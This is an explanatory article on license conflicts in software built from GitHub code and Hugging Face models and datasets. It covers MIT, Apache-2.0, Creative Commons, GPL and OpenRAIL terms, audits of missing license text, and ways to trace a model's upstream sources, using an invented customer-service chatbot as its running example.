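# License conflicts in LLM-powered software built from open-source code, Hugging Face models and training datasets

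## How licenses attach to code, models and datasets

LLM-powered software, such as chat assistants and coding tools, is software that loads or calls a large language model (LLM). Developers usually build it partly from code on GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, and models and datasets from Hugging Face, the equivalent host for machine learning. Each part has its own license or none. A license conflict arises when the finished product grants users a right that a part's license withholds, or omits a duty that the license imposes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call LLM-powered software LLMware in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They searched public code in February 2025 and found 12,180 GitHub repositories that together load 3,988 Hugging Face models.

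ShopChat, an invented project, answers customers' questions for small online shops. Its developer publishes the code on GitHub under the MIT license. One line of the code names a model on Hugging Face, and when the program first runs, a library downloads the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model's creator made it by fine-tuning, or further training, a large company's general-purpose model (the base model) on two datasets: a collection of customer-service conversations, and a set of questions and answers copied from a web forum. The fine-tuned model is labeled Apache-2.0. The base model is under its maker's own license, which forbids certain uses. The conversations are under a Creative Commons license that rules out commercial use, and the forum dataset has no license.

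This line of dependence, from datasets through base model and fine-tuned model to the application, is an AI supply chain. Anything used to build a component is upstream of it, and anything others build on that component is downstream. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, uploaders record these links in the model card, a README page for each model with fields for the license, the datasets and the base model. Wang and colleagues give a similar real example, in which the MIT-licensed GitHub project ML-Mamba loads two Apache-2.0 models trained on two MIT-licensed datasets.

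### No license means no permission

An original work is protected by copyright as soon as its author fixes it in a lasting form, such as a saved file, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* explains. Protection doesn't require registration, although the owner of an American work must apply for registration before suing. The rule is much the same abroad, because Article 5(2) of the *Berne Convention* (1971), the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making these rights depend on any formality. In the United States, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* reserves to the owner the rights to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it and distribute it, so by default anyone else needs the owner's permission to do these things.

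Publishing a work without a license doesn't give anyone permission to copy, change or redistribute it. This applies to ShopChat's forum dataset, even though anyone can download it from a public page. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* states the same rule for code.

Copyright law has exceptions, of which American fair use is the best known, and courts are still deciding how far it covers model training. The platforms' terms also give users some permissions. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 27, 2026, let other users view a public repository and "fork" it, meaning copy it into their own account on the site. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), which go further, anyone who makes a repository public gives every user a license to use, reproduce, distribute and make derivative works of the content "through our Services and functionalities". It is unclear how much that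 phrase covers. The terms count Hugging Face's open-source libraries among its Services, so a developer could argue that the license covers loading an unlicensed model with one of those libraries. The argument weakens once the developer copies the files into a product and sells it elsewhere, and it fails if the uploader never held the rights.

### A license gives only what the licensor has

A license is permission from the rights holder, usually on conditions. Reuse that breaks those conditions can fall outside the license and back under default copyright, which may leave the user in the same position as someone with no license. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) base their audit of AI licensing on this point in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

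It matters just as much who gives the permission. Suppose the person who copied the forum posts now adds an MIT label to the dataset. The label can cover whatever that person created, perhaps some notes or an original selection of posts. The posts themselves belong to the people who wrote them, and those people have agreed to nothing. A downloader who trusts the label in good faith is no better off, since there was no permission to pass along. The same limit applies one step down the chain. The fine-tuner can put their own contribution under Apache-2.0 but cannot release the base model from its maker's terms. (Whether the datasets' terms reach the weights at all is a separate and harder question.)

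The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorized, but it disclaims any warranty of title, so recipients get no assurance that the licensor fits that definition. The MIT license disclaims any warranty of non-infringement. Uploaders promise Hugging Face that they have the right to post their content, and GitHub's terms make uploaders responsible for having that right, but those terms are between the uploader and the platform and don't turn a mistaken label into a valid license.

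### What MIT and Apache-2.0 require

MIT and Apache-2.0 are permissive licenses, which allow nearly any use, including sale, if notices are kept. SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a standard catalogue of license texts, requires only that all copies or substantial portions of the software include the copyright notice and the permission notice, which is the license text itself. A variant called *MIT No Attribution* removes this requirement.

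Apache-2.0 has more conditions, and it also deals with patents.

| | MIT | Apache-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| License text | Include it in every copy | Give every recipient a copy |
| Copyright notice | Include it in every copy | Keep existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form |
| Changes | No duty to mark them | Put a prominent notice of change in each modified file |
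| NOTICE file | No such duty | If the original has one, reproduce its relevant attributions |
| Patents | No express grant | Express grant from each contributor, which ends for anyone who brings a patent suit over the work |

The NOTICE file is a plain text file of credits. A distributor must pass these credits on only if the original work includes a NOTICE file, and can put them in their own NOTICE file, in the source or documentation, or on a screen where the program normally shows such credits.

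Under the Apache license's patent grant, each contributor licenses only the patent claims that their contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work they contributed it to. The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* adds that the grant includes patents the contributor acquires later, but does not extend to further claims when the contribution is later combined with other software. If one of ShopChat's users sues someone, claiming that the Apache-licensed model infringes the user's patent, that user loses the patent licenses for the model on the day of filing. The clause mentions only patent licenses, so the user keeps their copyright license.

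These notice duties apply when someone distributes a copy. ShopChat's repository contains the model's name but not its weights, which each user's machine downloads from Hugging Face. On the plain wording of both licenses, a developer who ships the program this way does not distribute a copy of the model, so the duty to include the model's notices falls on whoever does. If the developer instead packs the weights into an installer, the installer must include the Apache license text and any notices that came with the model.

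### Copyleft, Creative Commons and AI-specific licenses

The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* defines copyleft as a way of making a program free while requiring all modified and extended versions to be free as well. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft license. Anyone who distributes a modified GPL program must license it under the GPL too.

Creative Commons licenses are standard licenses for text, images and other creative content, and dataset publishers often use them. Most require credit to the author. Some also ban commercial use, ban sharing adapted versions, or include a share-alike term. Share-alike is a form of copyleft that requires anyone who shares an adaptation to license it under the same or compatible terms.

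Lawyers and companies have written AI-specific licenses for models. Licenses in the OpenRAIL family broadly permit copying and modification, but their use restrictions prohibit everyone from using the model for certain purposes, such as some kinds of surveillance. The Llama community licenses are Meta's terms for its Llama models. Gupta (2025) points out in *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* that a model's license can determine whether a researcher may publish derivative works or commercialize the research later.

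### One product, several licenses

The MIT license in ShopChat's repository covers what ShopChat's developers own, which is the application code. Under GitHub's terms, other people's contributions come under the same license unless a separate agreement sets different terms, and the contributors still own what they wrote. The model keeps its own license, even though the program is useless without it.

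Open-source projects have combined code under different licenses for decades. The Apache Software Foundation's releases can include third-party code under its original license, along with a note that this license applies and any legally required notices. Apache-2.0 also lets people put different terms on their own modifications, or on a derivative work as a whole, if they still meet its conditions for the original code. According to the Foundation, the original code remains under Apache-2.0 even if someone changes every line.

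One product can lawfully contain parts under several licenses. Conflicts arise when the developer cannot meet all the terms at once, or tells users that one license covers everything. Even free software licenses can have incompatible terms. The Apache Software Foundation quotes the Free Software Foundation's view that Apache-2.0 is compatible with version 3 of the GPL but not version 2, because Apache-2.0 has requirements, including its patent termination clause, that version 2 lacks.

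There is disagreement about what else counts as a license conflict. Wang and colleagues include ML-Mamba because MIT and Apache-2.0 differ on patents and attribution. In ordinary license practice, this would not usually be called a conflict, because the MIT license covers ML-Mamba's code and the models stay under Apache-2.0. Apache-2.0 also excludes from its definition of derivative works anything that remains separable from the original or merely links to its interfaces. A developer can therefore comply with both licenses. A user who sees "MIT" on the front page may still wrongly assume that it covers the models too, but counting every such pairing as a conflict would greatly increase the number of conflicts found.

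### What changes when a component is a model

A conventional program may have hundreds of dependencies, but nearly all of them are code, under licenses written for code. An AI supply chain combines code, models and datasets, whose makers have different licensing habits. Across the repositories, models and datasets that Wang and colleagues collected, 26.5% were under MIT, 22.2% were under Apache-2.0, and 35.4% declared no license. Traditional software licenses dominated among licensed projects on GitHub, while AI-specific licenses held a substantial share on Hugging Face. Users seem less sure about model licenses than about code licenses. In samples of license-related discussions, 21.1% of those about models asked what the terms meant or allowed, compared with 3.6% of those about code.

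GitHub and Hugging Face also handle licenses differently. A GitHub project normally has a file called LICENSE in its top folder. On Hugging Face, the uploader enters the name of a license in the model card's metadata, and often adds no license text. Jewitt and colleagues checked artifacts labeled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause (another permissive license) for the full license text and at least one copyright notice. They found both in 74.2% of 16,408 GitHub applications, but in only 3.2% of 4,077 models and 2.3% of 1,015 datasets.

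It is less clear how much legal harm the missing files do. Google's widely used language model bert-base-uncased, for example, came with the Apache-2.0 text but named no copyright holder. Apache-2.0 requires distributors to retain existing copyright notices, and this model had none to retain. But the license defines the work it covers as one whose copyright notice indicates that the license applies, so a missing notice leaves some doubt about whether the license grant took effect. An owner who chose the Apache-2.0 label would struggle to object to people relying on it, but downstream users may be unable to tell who the owner is.

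The licenses fit poorly with some of the things people now apply them to. The MIT license gives permission to deal in "software and associated documentation files", yet ML-Mamba's two training datasets are under MIT. The Apache Software Foundation published Apache-2.0 in 2004 for code, and Google now reproduces the text in the documentation for its Gemma models. Some of its terms are awkward to apply to models. The license defines "source" as the preferred form for making modifications. For a model, that could be the weights, which fine-tuning changes, or the training data and code needed to build the model again. The duty to mark modified files suits source code, where a programmer can add a comment at the top of the file. Fine-tuning may alter billions of numbers in a file that people don't read directly, so the sensible place for the statement is the model card or a text file next to the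 weights, although the license mentions neither.

It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. The U.S. Copyright Office describes an original work as one that a human author creates independently and with at least a little creativity, and it excludes methods and processes from protection. People write the training code and choose the data, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. If copyright does not cover weights, using them requires no copyright license, and the maker of ShopChat's base model would need another legal basis, most likely a contract, to enforce its restrictions.

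## Finding the models and datasets a project uses and the licenses they carry

Checking whether ShopChat can keep its MIT label starts with a list of every model and dataset behind it. For ordinary code libraries, the package manager that installs them records the exact version of each one in a lockfile, which license scanners read. ShopChat's lockfile names the library that downloads the model, but the model's own name appears only as text in the source code. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Label*, a study of how license terms disappear along AI supply chains, that finding an application's models therefore requires searching its code.

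### Building the list

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Search the code for calls that load a model. With Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual call is `from_pretrained`, with the model's name in the parentheses after it.
2. Open the model's page on Hugging Face and write down its full name, in the form owner/model, and the version the program uses.
3. Read three fields in the model card: `license`, `base_model` and `datasets`.
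4. Do the same for each base model and dataset named there, then for their own sources, until no new name turns up.

ShopChat's code contains one such call. The model's card lists the base model and the two datasets, and the datasets' cards should list the sources their makers collected or copied.

Searching for model names alone gives false hits. For their permissive-washing audit, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for the full names of thousands of models and found them in Python files from 194,674 repositories. They then parsed each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, and compared its function calls with 8,968 known ways of loading a model. About one repository in seven mentioned a model but had no recognizable call that loaded it. The audit left out notebooks, which mix code with text and results. Including them would have added 54,117 repositories to the original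 search. Someone checking their own project should also search notebooks, configuration files and shell scripts.

Model names can be ambiguous. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) mapped 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets using data from July 2024. In 16,477 cases, an uploader had listed a base model without naming its owner. Someone who writes "roberta-base" probably means Facebook's well-known model, but 39 other models had the same name. In addition, 596 models had been renamed. Hugging Face redirects old names to the current page, though it's unclear how long those redirects last.

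Automated tools also can't retrieve some model cards. Stalnaker and colleagues could not get about 1% of model cards through Hugging Face's API, nearly always because the owner required visitors to accept terms first. A person has to log in and accept those terms, which may bind that person as a contract, so it's worth saving a copy.

The fourth step can take a while. Stalnaker and colleagues traced 53,151 chains from a base model to its last known derivative. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. They also found 34,159 dataset entries that matched no public dataset on Hugging Face. Another 675 models were listed as their own base, so an automated search has to track which models it has visited to avoid looping. In 1,416 cases, an uploader had put a model in the field for datasets. That might be a mistake, or the uploader might have trained on the other model's output,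 in which case the other model's terms matter too.

Mistakes like these last because a model runs just as well even with the wrong base model on its card. Stalnaker's shorter account of the same research, *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, compares model cards with the manifest files that list a program's libraries. If a developer misspells a library in a manifest, the program won't install properly, and somebody fixes it.

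### What the search misses

Some programs build a model's name at runtime, for example by adding a size the user chose to the name of a model family. Others read the name from a settings file or an environment variable. Searching the code will then find the call that loads the model, but not the model's name. The surest check is to run every feature of the program and see what it downloads. The downloads are fairly easy to identify because Hugging Face's library keeps them in a cache folder, sorted by owner and name.

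An adapter is easy to overlook. It is a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves, so a program that uses one loads two components, often from different owners and under different licenses. The adapter's configuration file normally includes the base model's name, even if the adapter's model card does not.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Users often upload quantized copies of other people's models, and they don't always copy the license correctly. In the July 2024 data, 2,363 models were listed as based on the same quantized copy of Llama 3, which was labeled with the Llama 2 license. A more careful uploader had quantized a descendant of Llama 2 that its creator had labeled "other". They kept that label, added Meta's license files, and told readers to treat the model as being under both licenses. They had also asked Hugging Face how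 to handle this, but it had no official position yet.

A program may also use a hosted model, which runs on another company's servers and answers requests over the internet. The developer never receives the weights, and there may be no model card. The provider's terms of service take the place of the license. You can find hosted models by searching the code for providers' client libraries and web addresses.

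The largest gap is undisclosed training data. Jewitt and colleagues found that of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 29.6% declared a base model and only 7.1% declared any training datasets. A year earlier, Stalnaker and colleagues had found that 15.4% declared a base model and 9.9% declared datasets. Almost every model must have had some training data, so an empty `datasets` field usually means the uploader didn't fill it in.

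Other files sometimes help, such as the config.json file that comes with most models for the Transformers library, which needs it to build the model before loading the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot called rockchatbot, whose config.json names its parent, Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. Ajibode and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict missing metadata from the settings in these files and the tags on the model's page. Using data on 317,133 language models, they predicted a model's type with 97.7% accuracy, and they also predicted missing licenses. A predicted license is worth following up but doesn't give permission to use the model, because the owner chooses the license and that choice can't be determined from configuration settings.

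### Reading the license label

Many components have no license label. In July 2024, 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face had one in a form that software could read. In *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), the software industry analyst firm RedMonk counted about 2.9 million models and found that almost 70% had no license. The most popular models are much more likely to state one. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded language and other foundation models in January 2026 and found that 85.0% stated a license.

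Among models with a license label, the mix of licenses has changed little. RedMonk found about two and a half times as many Apache-licensed models as MIT-licensed ones, with the OpenRAIL family next. In 2024, when the site had only a quarter as many models, the ratio was about 2.3. More than two thirds of the licensed models in RedMonk's count had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

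These counts take the labels at face value, and RedMonk warns against relying on the labels too much. Some models trained using Llama carry an Apache label, which Llama's terms don't allow. Some projects from Mistral and the makers of Kimi use a "Modified MIT License", and RedMonk considers the changes large enough that the result is neither MIT nor open source. Most of these projects have the label "other", but a hurried uploader could easily pick "mit".

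A model without a license tag may still have a license listed elsewhere. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models without a license tag and found a license for 16 of them. Nine were on a linked GitHub page, six were in the README text or a license file, and one was in a tag the model's owner had since added. They found no license for the other 84 models.

The label "other" on Hugging Face covers custom licenses and anything else outside its standard list. Among the 25 most-downloaded models with this label, the terms were usually in a license file, but for two models even a web search didn't find them. The terms were much harder to find in a random sample of 25, where ten models had blank model cards and two more had empty license files. Hugging Face also offers the label "unknown" without explaining when to use it, and 4,419 models and 2,194 datasets had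 that label in 2024.

A few components have more than one license. Stalnaker and colleagues found 48 models labeled both Apache-2.0 and CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons license that prohibits commercial use. The metadata cannot show whether users can choose between the two, must follow both, or should apply each to a different part of the model. A company could sell a product that uses the model if it can choose Apache-2.0, but not if it must follow both licenses.

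### Checking the label against other sources

A label is one uploader's statement about a license, so it needs checking against other sources. The first to check is the license file, if there is one, because it may contain a different version of the license or modified terms. The research paper that introduced a dataset may limit it to academic use. If the uploader copied the data, the original website or repository may have its own terms. If a model generated some of the data, its provider's terms may restrict how the output is used. OpenAI's and Meta's terms, for instance, have restricted using output to develop competing models.

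*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) was an early large check of this kind, in which legal and machine learning experts traced popular datasets back to their creators. The published version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers more than 1,800 text datasets. The 2023 study found that hosting sites left more than 70% of the licenses unspecified. Tracing cut that share to 30%, so many of the datasets that seemed to have no license did have one at the source. Where Hugging Face did give a license, 66% of those the team analyzed were in a different category of use, such as commercial or non-commercial, from the license the team traced to the author, and the Hugging Face label was often the more permissive. These figures are three years old, and uploaders may have corrected some labels since.

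Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated the search and traced sources further back. Their AI agent, built at LG AI Research, starts from a dataset's web page, finds its license terms and sources, and then repeats the search for each source. They ran it on 3,612 datasets, chiefly the most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face, and identified 17,429 separate datasets, models, websites and tools.

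The agent scores each of these on a list of legal criteria, such as permission to modify the data or the presence of personal information. Scores run from 1, the highest risk, to 5. To rate a dataset $x$ together with its sources, it calculates

$$R_{agg}(x) = \sum_c w_c \min_{d \in D(x)} R_c(d)$$

Here $R_c(d)$ is the score of item $d$ on criterion $c$, $w_c$ is the weight of that criterion, and $D(x)$ is the dataset plus everything upstream of it. For each criterion, the agent uses the lowest score anywhere in the chain. A dataset that scores 5 for permission to modify gets a 1 if any of its sources, however small, scores 1.

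The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, has an MIT label and, judged by itself, was in a low-risk class that allows commercial use. After the agent traced it to GPT-4 and to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, it moved to the highest-risk class, which Kim and colleagues consider unfit even for internal use at a company. Of the 2,852 datasets in the collection whose own terms allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still qualified for it after the agent included their sources.

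The other 79% are better read as datasets that a very cautious company would hold back than as datasets that are illegal to use. The rule assumes that every upstream problem carries through to the final dataset, no matter how little of the source remains in it or whether the law would extend the restriction that far. Some criteria, such as those on privacy and known disputes, also cover more than licenses.

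In a test on 216 datasets, the agent identified sources more accurately than lawyers with at least 20 hours of training in the task. Its lists had an 81% overlap with the correct ones, compared with 64% for the lawyers' lists. On license terms, the agent scored 96% and the lawyers 88%. The agent took under a minute per dataset, while the lawyers took about 40 minutes. Kim and colleagues were testing their own product, and trained legal experts produced the answer key in another round of work, but the comparison still suggests that a careful person working by hand will miss some sources. The September 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity scored below 30% on sources, but that is weak evidence about current models.

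### When the label has no license text behind it

A model or dataset can have a correct license label and still lack the license text and copyright notice that permissive licenses require people to pass on. Jewitt and colleagues call this permissive washing, and their February 2026 audit measured how common it is.

The study started with all the models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those that at least one user had liked, along with the models they came from. It then kept only models that had declared training data, either their own or an ancestor's, and were loaded by a GitHub application with at least one star. This gave 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of these chains, all three components had an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. The study checked every component in those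 chains with ScanCode, an open-source license scanner, and counted a license text as present if it matched at least 90% of the standard wording.

| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| License text missing | 96.5% | 95.8% | 8.1% |
| Copyright notice missing | 97.0% | 95.2% | 23.6% |
| Both present | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Prominent organizations did no better. Of 462 permissively labeled models and datasets from 15 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven had both the license text and a notice. The scanner checked only files with likely names, such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README, so it could have missed license text stored elsewhere. But when the team scanned every file in a sample of repositories, they found that the shortcut had missed all the license information in only 2.2% of models and 1.4% of datasets.

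In the audit, Jewitt and colleagues also took the few datasets and models that had both a license text and a copyright notice, and searched for the same notice in the models and applications built from them. They found the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (27.59%) and the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%).

The dataset percentage is based on only 58 links, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. The search also required the same wording, so it would miss a rephrased notice. A bigger problem with the application figure is that many applications may have had no duty to include the notice. ShopChat, for instance, doesn't ship the model's weights, but the audit would still count it as a failure. The 5.75% shows how rarely applications credit their models, but the number that broke a license is unknown.

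The audit also rests on the legal premise that a missing license file can undo a license the rights holder named in the metadata. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the license text contains both the permission and its conditions. If a repository contains only the word "MIT", it's unclear what the owner has granted, and anyone who redistributes the work has no text to pass on, which could put their use outside the license. The audit cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 decision in which an American appeals court held that copyright owners can enforce the conditions of an open-source license.

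On the other reading, the label is enough because it points to a published standard text. An owner who picks "apache-2.0" from Hugging Face's list has made clear which terms they are offering. People who redistribute someone else's work must include the text, but owners don't need a license for their own. Chae and colleagues lend this some support by describing open-source licenses as public grants that take effect without the other side's agreement, and they also cite *Jacobsen*, the 2008 case. But they were writing about use policies, not missing license files. *Jacobsen* doesn't settle the matter either, since the owner in that case had supplied the license and the dispute was over a user who ignored its conditions.

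The second reading is more convincing where the owner has chosen a single standard license and could hardly object to people relying on it. Downstream users can also fix most of the problem by adding the standard license text, which is easy to find. A missing copyright notice is harder to fix, because the MIT text has blanks for the year and the owner's name, and a Hugging Face username may not be enough to fill them.

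Missing license text matters more when the label is vague. In 2024, 10.5% of licensed models had the label "openrail", which refers to a family of licenses with different versions, so without the text a user can't be sure which purposes the license forbids. The label "other" is even less specific. Adding the full text makes no difference, however, if the uploader never had the rights. The figures of 96.5% for datasets and 95.8% for models therefore measure missing license documentation, and the share that is actually unlicensed is probably much lower.

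### Recording the result

When sources disagree, the record should include each version of the terms, where it appeared, who published it and when, with a saved copy because owners edit their pages. It shouldn't adopt the most permissive version by default. A statement from the rights holder normally counts for more than a label from someone who uploaded a copy. If the same owner has published two different licenses, it is best to ask which one applies and plan around the stricter one until the owner answers. If there is no license anywhere, the entry should be "none found", followed by a list of the places searched. For ShopChat's forum dataset, those places are the Hugging Face page, any linked repository and the forum's terms of use.

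Software companies already track the components of their code in a software bill of materials, which lists each component's version, license and relationships to other components. The two main formats, SPDX (since version 3.0) and CycloneDX (since version 1.5), can also describe models and datasets. SPDX is useful for disputed license labels because it separates the declared license, which the component's owner stated, from the concluded license, which is the opinion of whoever prepared the record. It also distinguishes between NONE, for a component with no license, and NOASSERTION, for one where the preparer hasn't reached a conclusion.

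In plain words, a record for ShopChat's model would look like this:

| Entry | ShopChat's model | Can software fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Full owner/model name and the exact revision | Yes |
| Declared license | Apache-2.0 | Yes, from the model card |
| License text and notices | Copies of any files found, or "none found" | Yes, with a scanner |
| Base model | The large company's model, under its own license | If the uploader named it |
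| Relationship to base model | Fine-tuned | If the uploader stated it |
| Training data | Customer-service conversations, non-commercial; forum questions and answers, no license | If the uploader named it |
| Source of the data | For the forum dataset, posts by the forum's users | Rarely |
| Concluded license | Apache-2.0 for the fine-tuner's own work; the base maker's terms for the base model; effect of the datasets' terms undecided | No, this takes legal judgment |

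Some tools already produce such records. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites ALOHA, which generates AI bills of materials for Hugging Face. But a bill of materials generated from model cards can only be as complete as the cards, and Stalnaker concluded that they leave out too much, especially training data, to serve as bills of materials themselves. It is also often unclear how a model was made from its base model. This matters because the Llama 3 license, for example, allowed people to fine-tune the model but not to train a competing model on its output. In 2024 Hugging Face had no standard way to record whether a model was fine-tuned from another or trained on its output. Uploaders can now state how they made a model from its parent, but Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half leave that field empty, and more than half leave out the license too.

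Better software will close only part of this gap. Kim and colleagues found license terms for 8,072 of the 17,429 items their agent traced. They checked the others by hand and found that the terms were missing mainly because the license information wasn't on the web.

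## License terms that go beyond MIT and Apache-2.0

ShopChat's record lists two licenses that are very different from MIT and Apache-2.0: the Creative Commons license on the customer-service conversations and the base model maker's own license. Whether they conflict with ShopChat's label depends on what rights the label grants and when the upstream licenses' obligations take effect. MIT lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", which includes selling and sublicensing it (giving other people rights in it), and Apache-2.0 grants much the same freedom.

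Many duties in upstream licenses start only when someone passes on a copy, but others start when someone runs a service or uses the material. Even when a term applies, a court might not enforce it against people further down the chain.

### Creative Commons licenses

CC BY allows any use, including sale, but anyone who shares the material with the public must credit the creator. Version 4.0, published by Creative Commons, requires them to keep the creator's name, the copyright notice, the license and disclaimer notices, and a link to the original, if the creator supplied them. They must also state whether they changed the material, and include or link to the license. One link to a page with all these details can be enough.

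A CC BY dataset can be included in an MIT repository if the developer lists the credits and makes clear that the MIT license doesn't cover the dataset. Putting the whole repository under MIT would drop the duty to credit the creator and to mark changes. An Apache-2.0 label would also imply a patent license that the creator never gave, because Creative Commons licenses exclude patents.

CC BY-SA adds a share-alike requirement. Anyone who shares an adaptation they have made must license it under the same Creative Commons license, a later version of it, or a license that Creative Commons has approved as compatible. For BY-SA 4.0, the approved licenses include GPLv3 but not MIT or Apache-2.0. If ShopChat's developer translates a BY-SA dataset into Spanish and publishes the translation under MIT, the licenses conflict. Merely converting the file to another format doesn't create an adaptation,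 and storing the dataset next to ShopChat's code doesn't put the code under BY-SA.

European law has a separate database right, which protects a collection even when its entries have no copyright. If someone copies a substantial part of a BY-SA database into a database in which they hold this right, the new database counts as an adaptation, but its individual entries do not.

CC BY-NC gives permission for non-commercial purposes only. The license defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation* explains that the test is the purpose of the use, not who the user is, so a company can use NC material for a non-commercial purpose, and a charity can break the license by selling it. The amount used doesn't matter, so a publisher can't include even one NC essay in a book of essays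 that it sells.

ShopChat shows how this conflicts with an MIT label. Its developer gives the program away, which may well be non-commercial, but the shops use it to sell things, which the MIT license allows. If the NC term on the conversations also applies to the model, an MIT label covering both code and model would offer the shops a right that the dataset's owner withheld. The owner could still sell the developer a commercial license, since NC terms don't restrict the owner.

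The NC limit also applies earlier than the other conditions. According to Creative Commons' guide to AI training, the duties to give credit and share alike apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation, whereas the NC limit covers every use that needs permission under copyright. A company that trains a model on BY-SA data and keeps it in-house therefore has no share-alike duty, but if it does the same with NC data for a commercial product, it may be outside the license as soon as it copies the data. Version 4.0 made this clearer by moving the limit from the list of conditions into the grant itself, which Creative Commons described as the better place for a major limitation. A commercial user therefore has no license for that use.

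The guide also sets out a cautious way to follow the licenses when training a model:

- For attribution, link to the source of the dataset.
- For share-alike data, release the model under the same license.
- For NC data, avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model.
- Leave out data under a NoDerivatives license, which bans sharing adaptations.

According to the guide, this will probably go further than the law requires. The licenses don't apply where an exception to copyright, such as fair use, already permits the use. Since such exceptions often cover training, Creative Commons concludes that its license conditions have "limited application to machine reuse". Following the cautious reading is safer for a developer, but it can be very restrictive, since one NC dataset would rule out a commercial model.

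A user who violates a Creative Commons 4.0 license loses it automatically but gets it back if they fix the violation within 30 days of discovering it. Adding a missing credit in that time is easier than fixing a model already trained in violation of the license.

### GPL and AGPL

Version 3 of the GPL lets anyone run a program or modify it privately without publishing anything. The main duties start when they "convey" the program, which means letting other people make or receive copies. They must then license the whole work under the GPL and provide its source code. Letting people use the program over a network doesn't count as conveying.

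The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) closes that gap for modified programs. If ShopChat's developer changes an AGPL program and runs it as a website, the developer must offer the site's users the source code of the changed version. Running an unmodified AGPL program on a server doesn't trigger this duty.

Suppose ShopChat is built around a GPL library and its developer distributes the two as one program. Users who see the MIT label would think they can turn the program into a closed-source product, but the library's license forbids that. The developer must offer the combined program under the GPL, but can keep the MIT license on their own files, which other people can then reuse without the library. This requirement does not apply to ShopChat just because a separate GPL program is stored on the same disk.

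The GPL was written for programs, and its text doesn't settle whether model weights are part of the program that loads them or just data that the program reads, like a photo opened in an image editor. Weights seem more like data when the program can load many different models, and more like part of the program when the developer ships it with a single model and neither is useful without the other.

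If the model counts as part of the work, the GPL is incompatible with most use restrictions. It forbids distributors from imposing "further restrictions" on the rights it grants, which include running the program for any purpose. Section 7 allows a few additional terms, such as limits on the use of trademarks. Any other non-permissive term added to the license counts as a further restriction, and recipients may remove it (GPL text reprinted on ManualsLib).

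That right of removal doesn't cover a model's use restrictions, because the model's owner never released the model under the GPL. The library's license requires the distributor to pass on the combined work without use restrictions, but the model's license requires the distributor to pass on the model's restrictions. Under version 3 of the GPL, a distributor who can't satisfy both licenses may not convey the work at all. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) likewise warns that a developer with GPL dependencies may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL license. Developers usually avoid the conflict by keeping the program and model separate or by getting an exception from the copyright owners.

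### OpenRAIL licenses

RAIL stands for Responsible AI License. McDuff and colleagues call a RAIL license "Open" if it restricts certain behavior but otherwise allows unlimited use, modification and distribution, as long as the restrictions go with every copy. A RAIL license that allows only research, such as AI Pubs RAIL, therefore isn't an OpenRAIL license.

McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories with RAIL licenses on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when RAIL licenses covered 24.0% of all licensed models. Many of these models were image generators, because Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, had a RAIL license. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

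The study sorted 77 clauses from seven responsible AI licenses, including Llama 2's, into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most also covered privacy, and some had rules on medical or military use. Nearly every clause was a flat ban, though a few had exceptions. For example, one common ban on medical advice exempts uses overseen by a medical professional.

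Some of these bans could apply to an ordinary product. The BigScience research project's license for its language model BLOOM forbids publishing generated text without making clear that a machine wrote it, and forbids fully automated decisions that create or change a binding obligation. If ShopChat used BLOOM, it would have to tell customers that they were talking to a machine, and a feature that approved refunds automatically might break the license.

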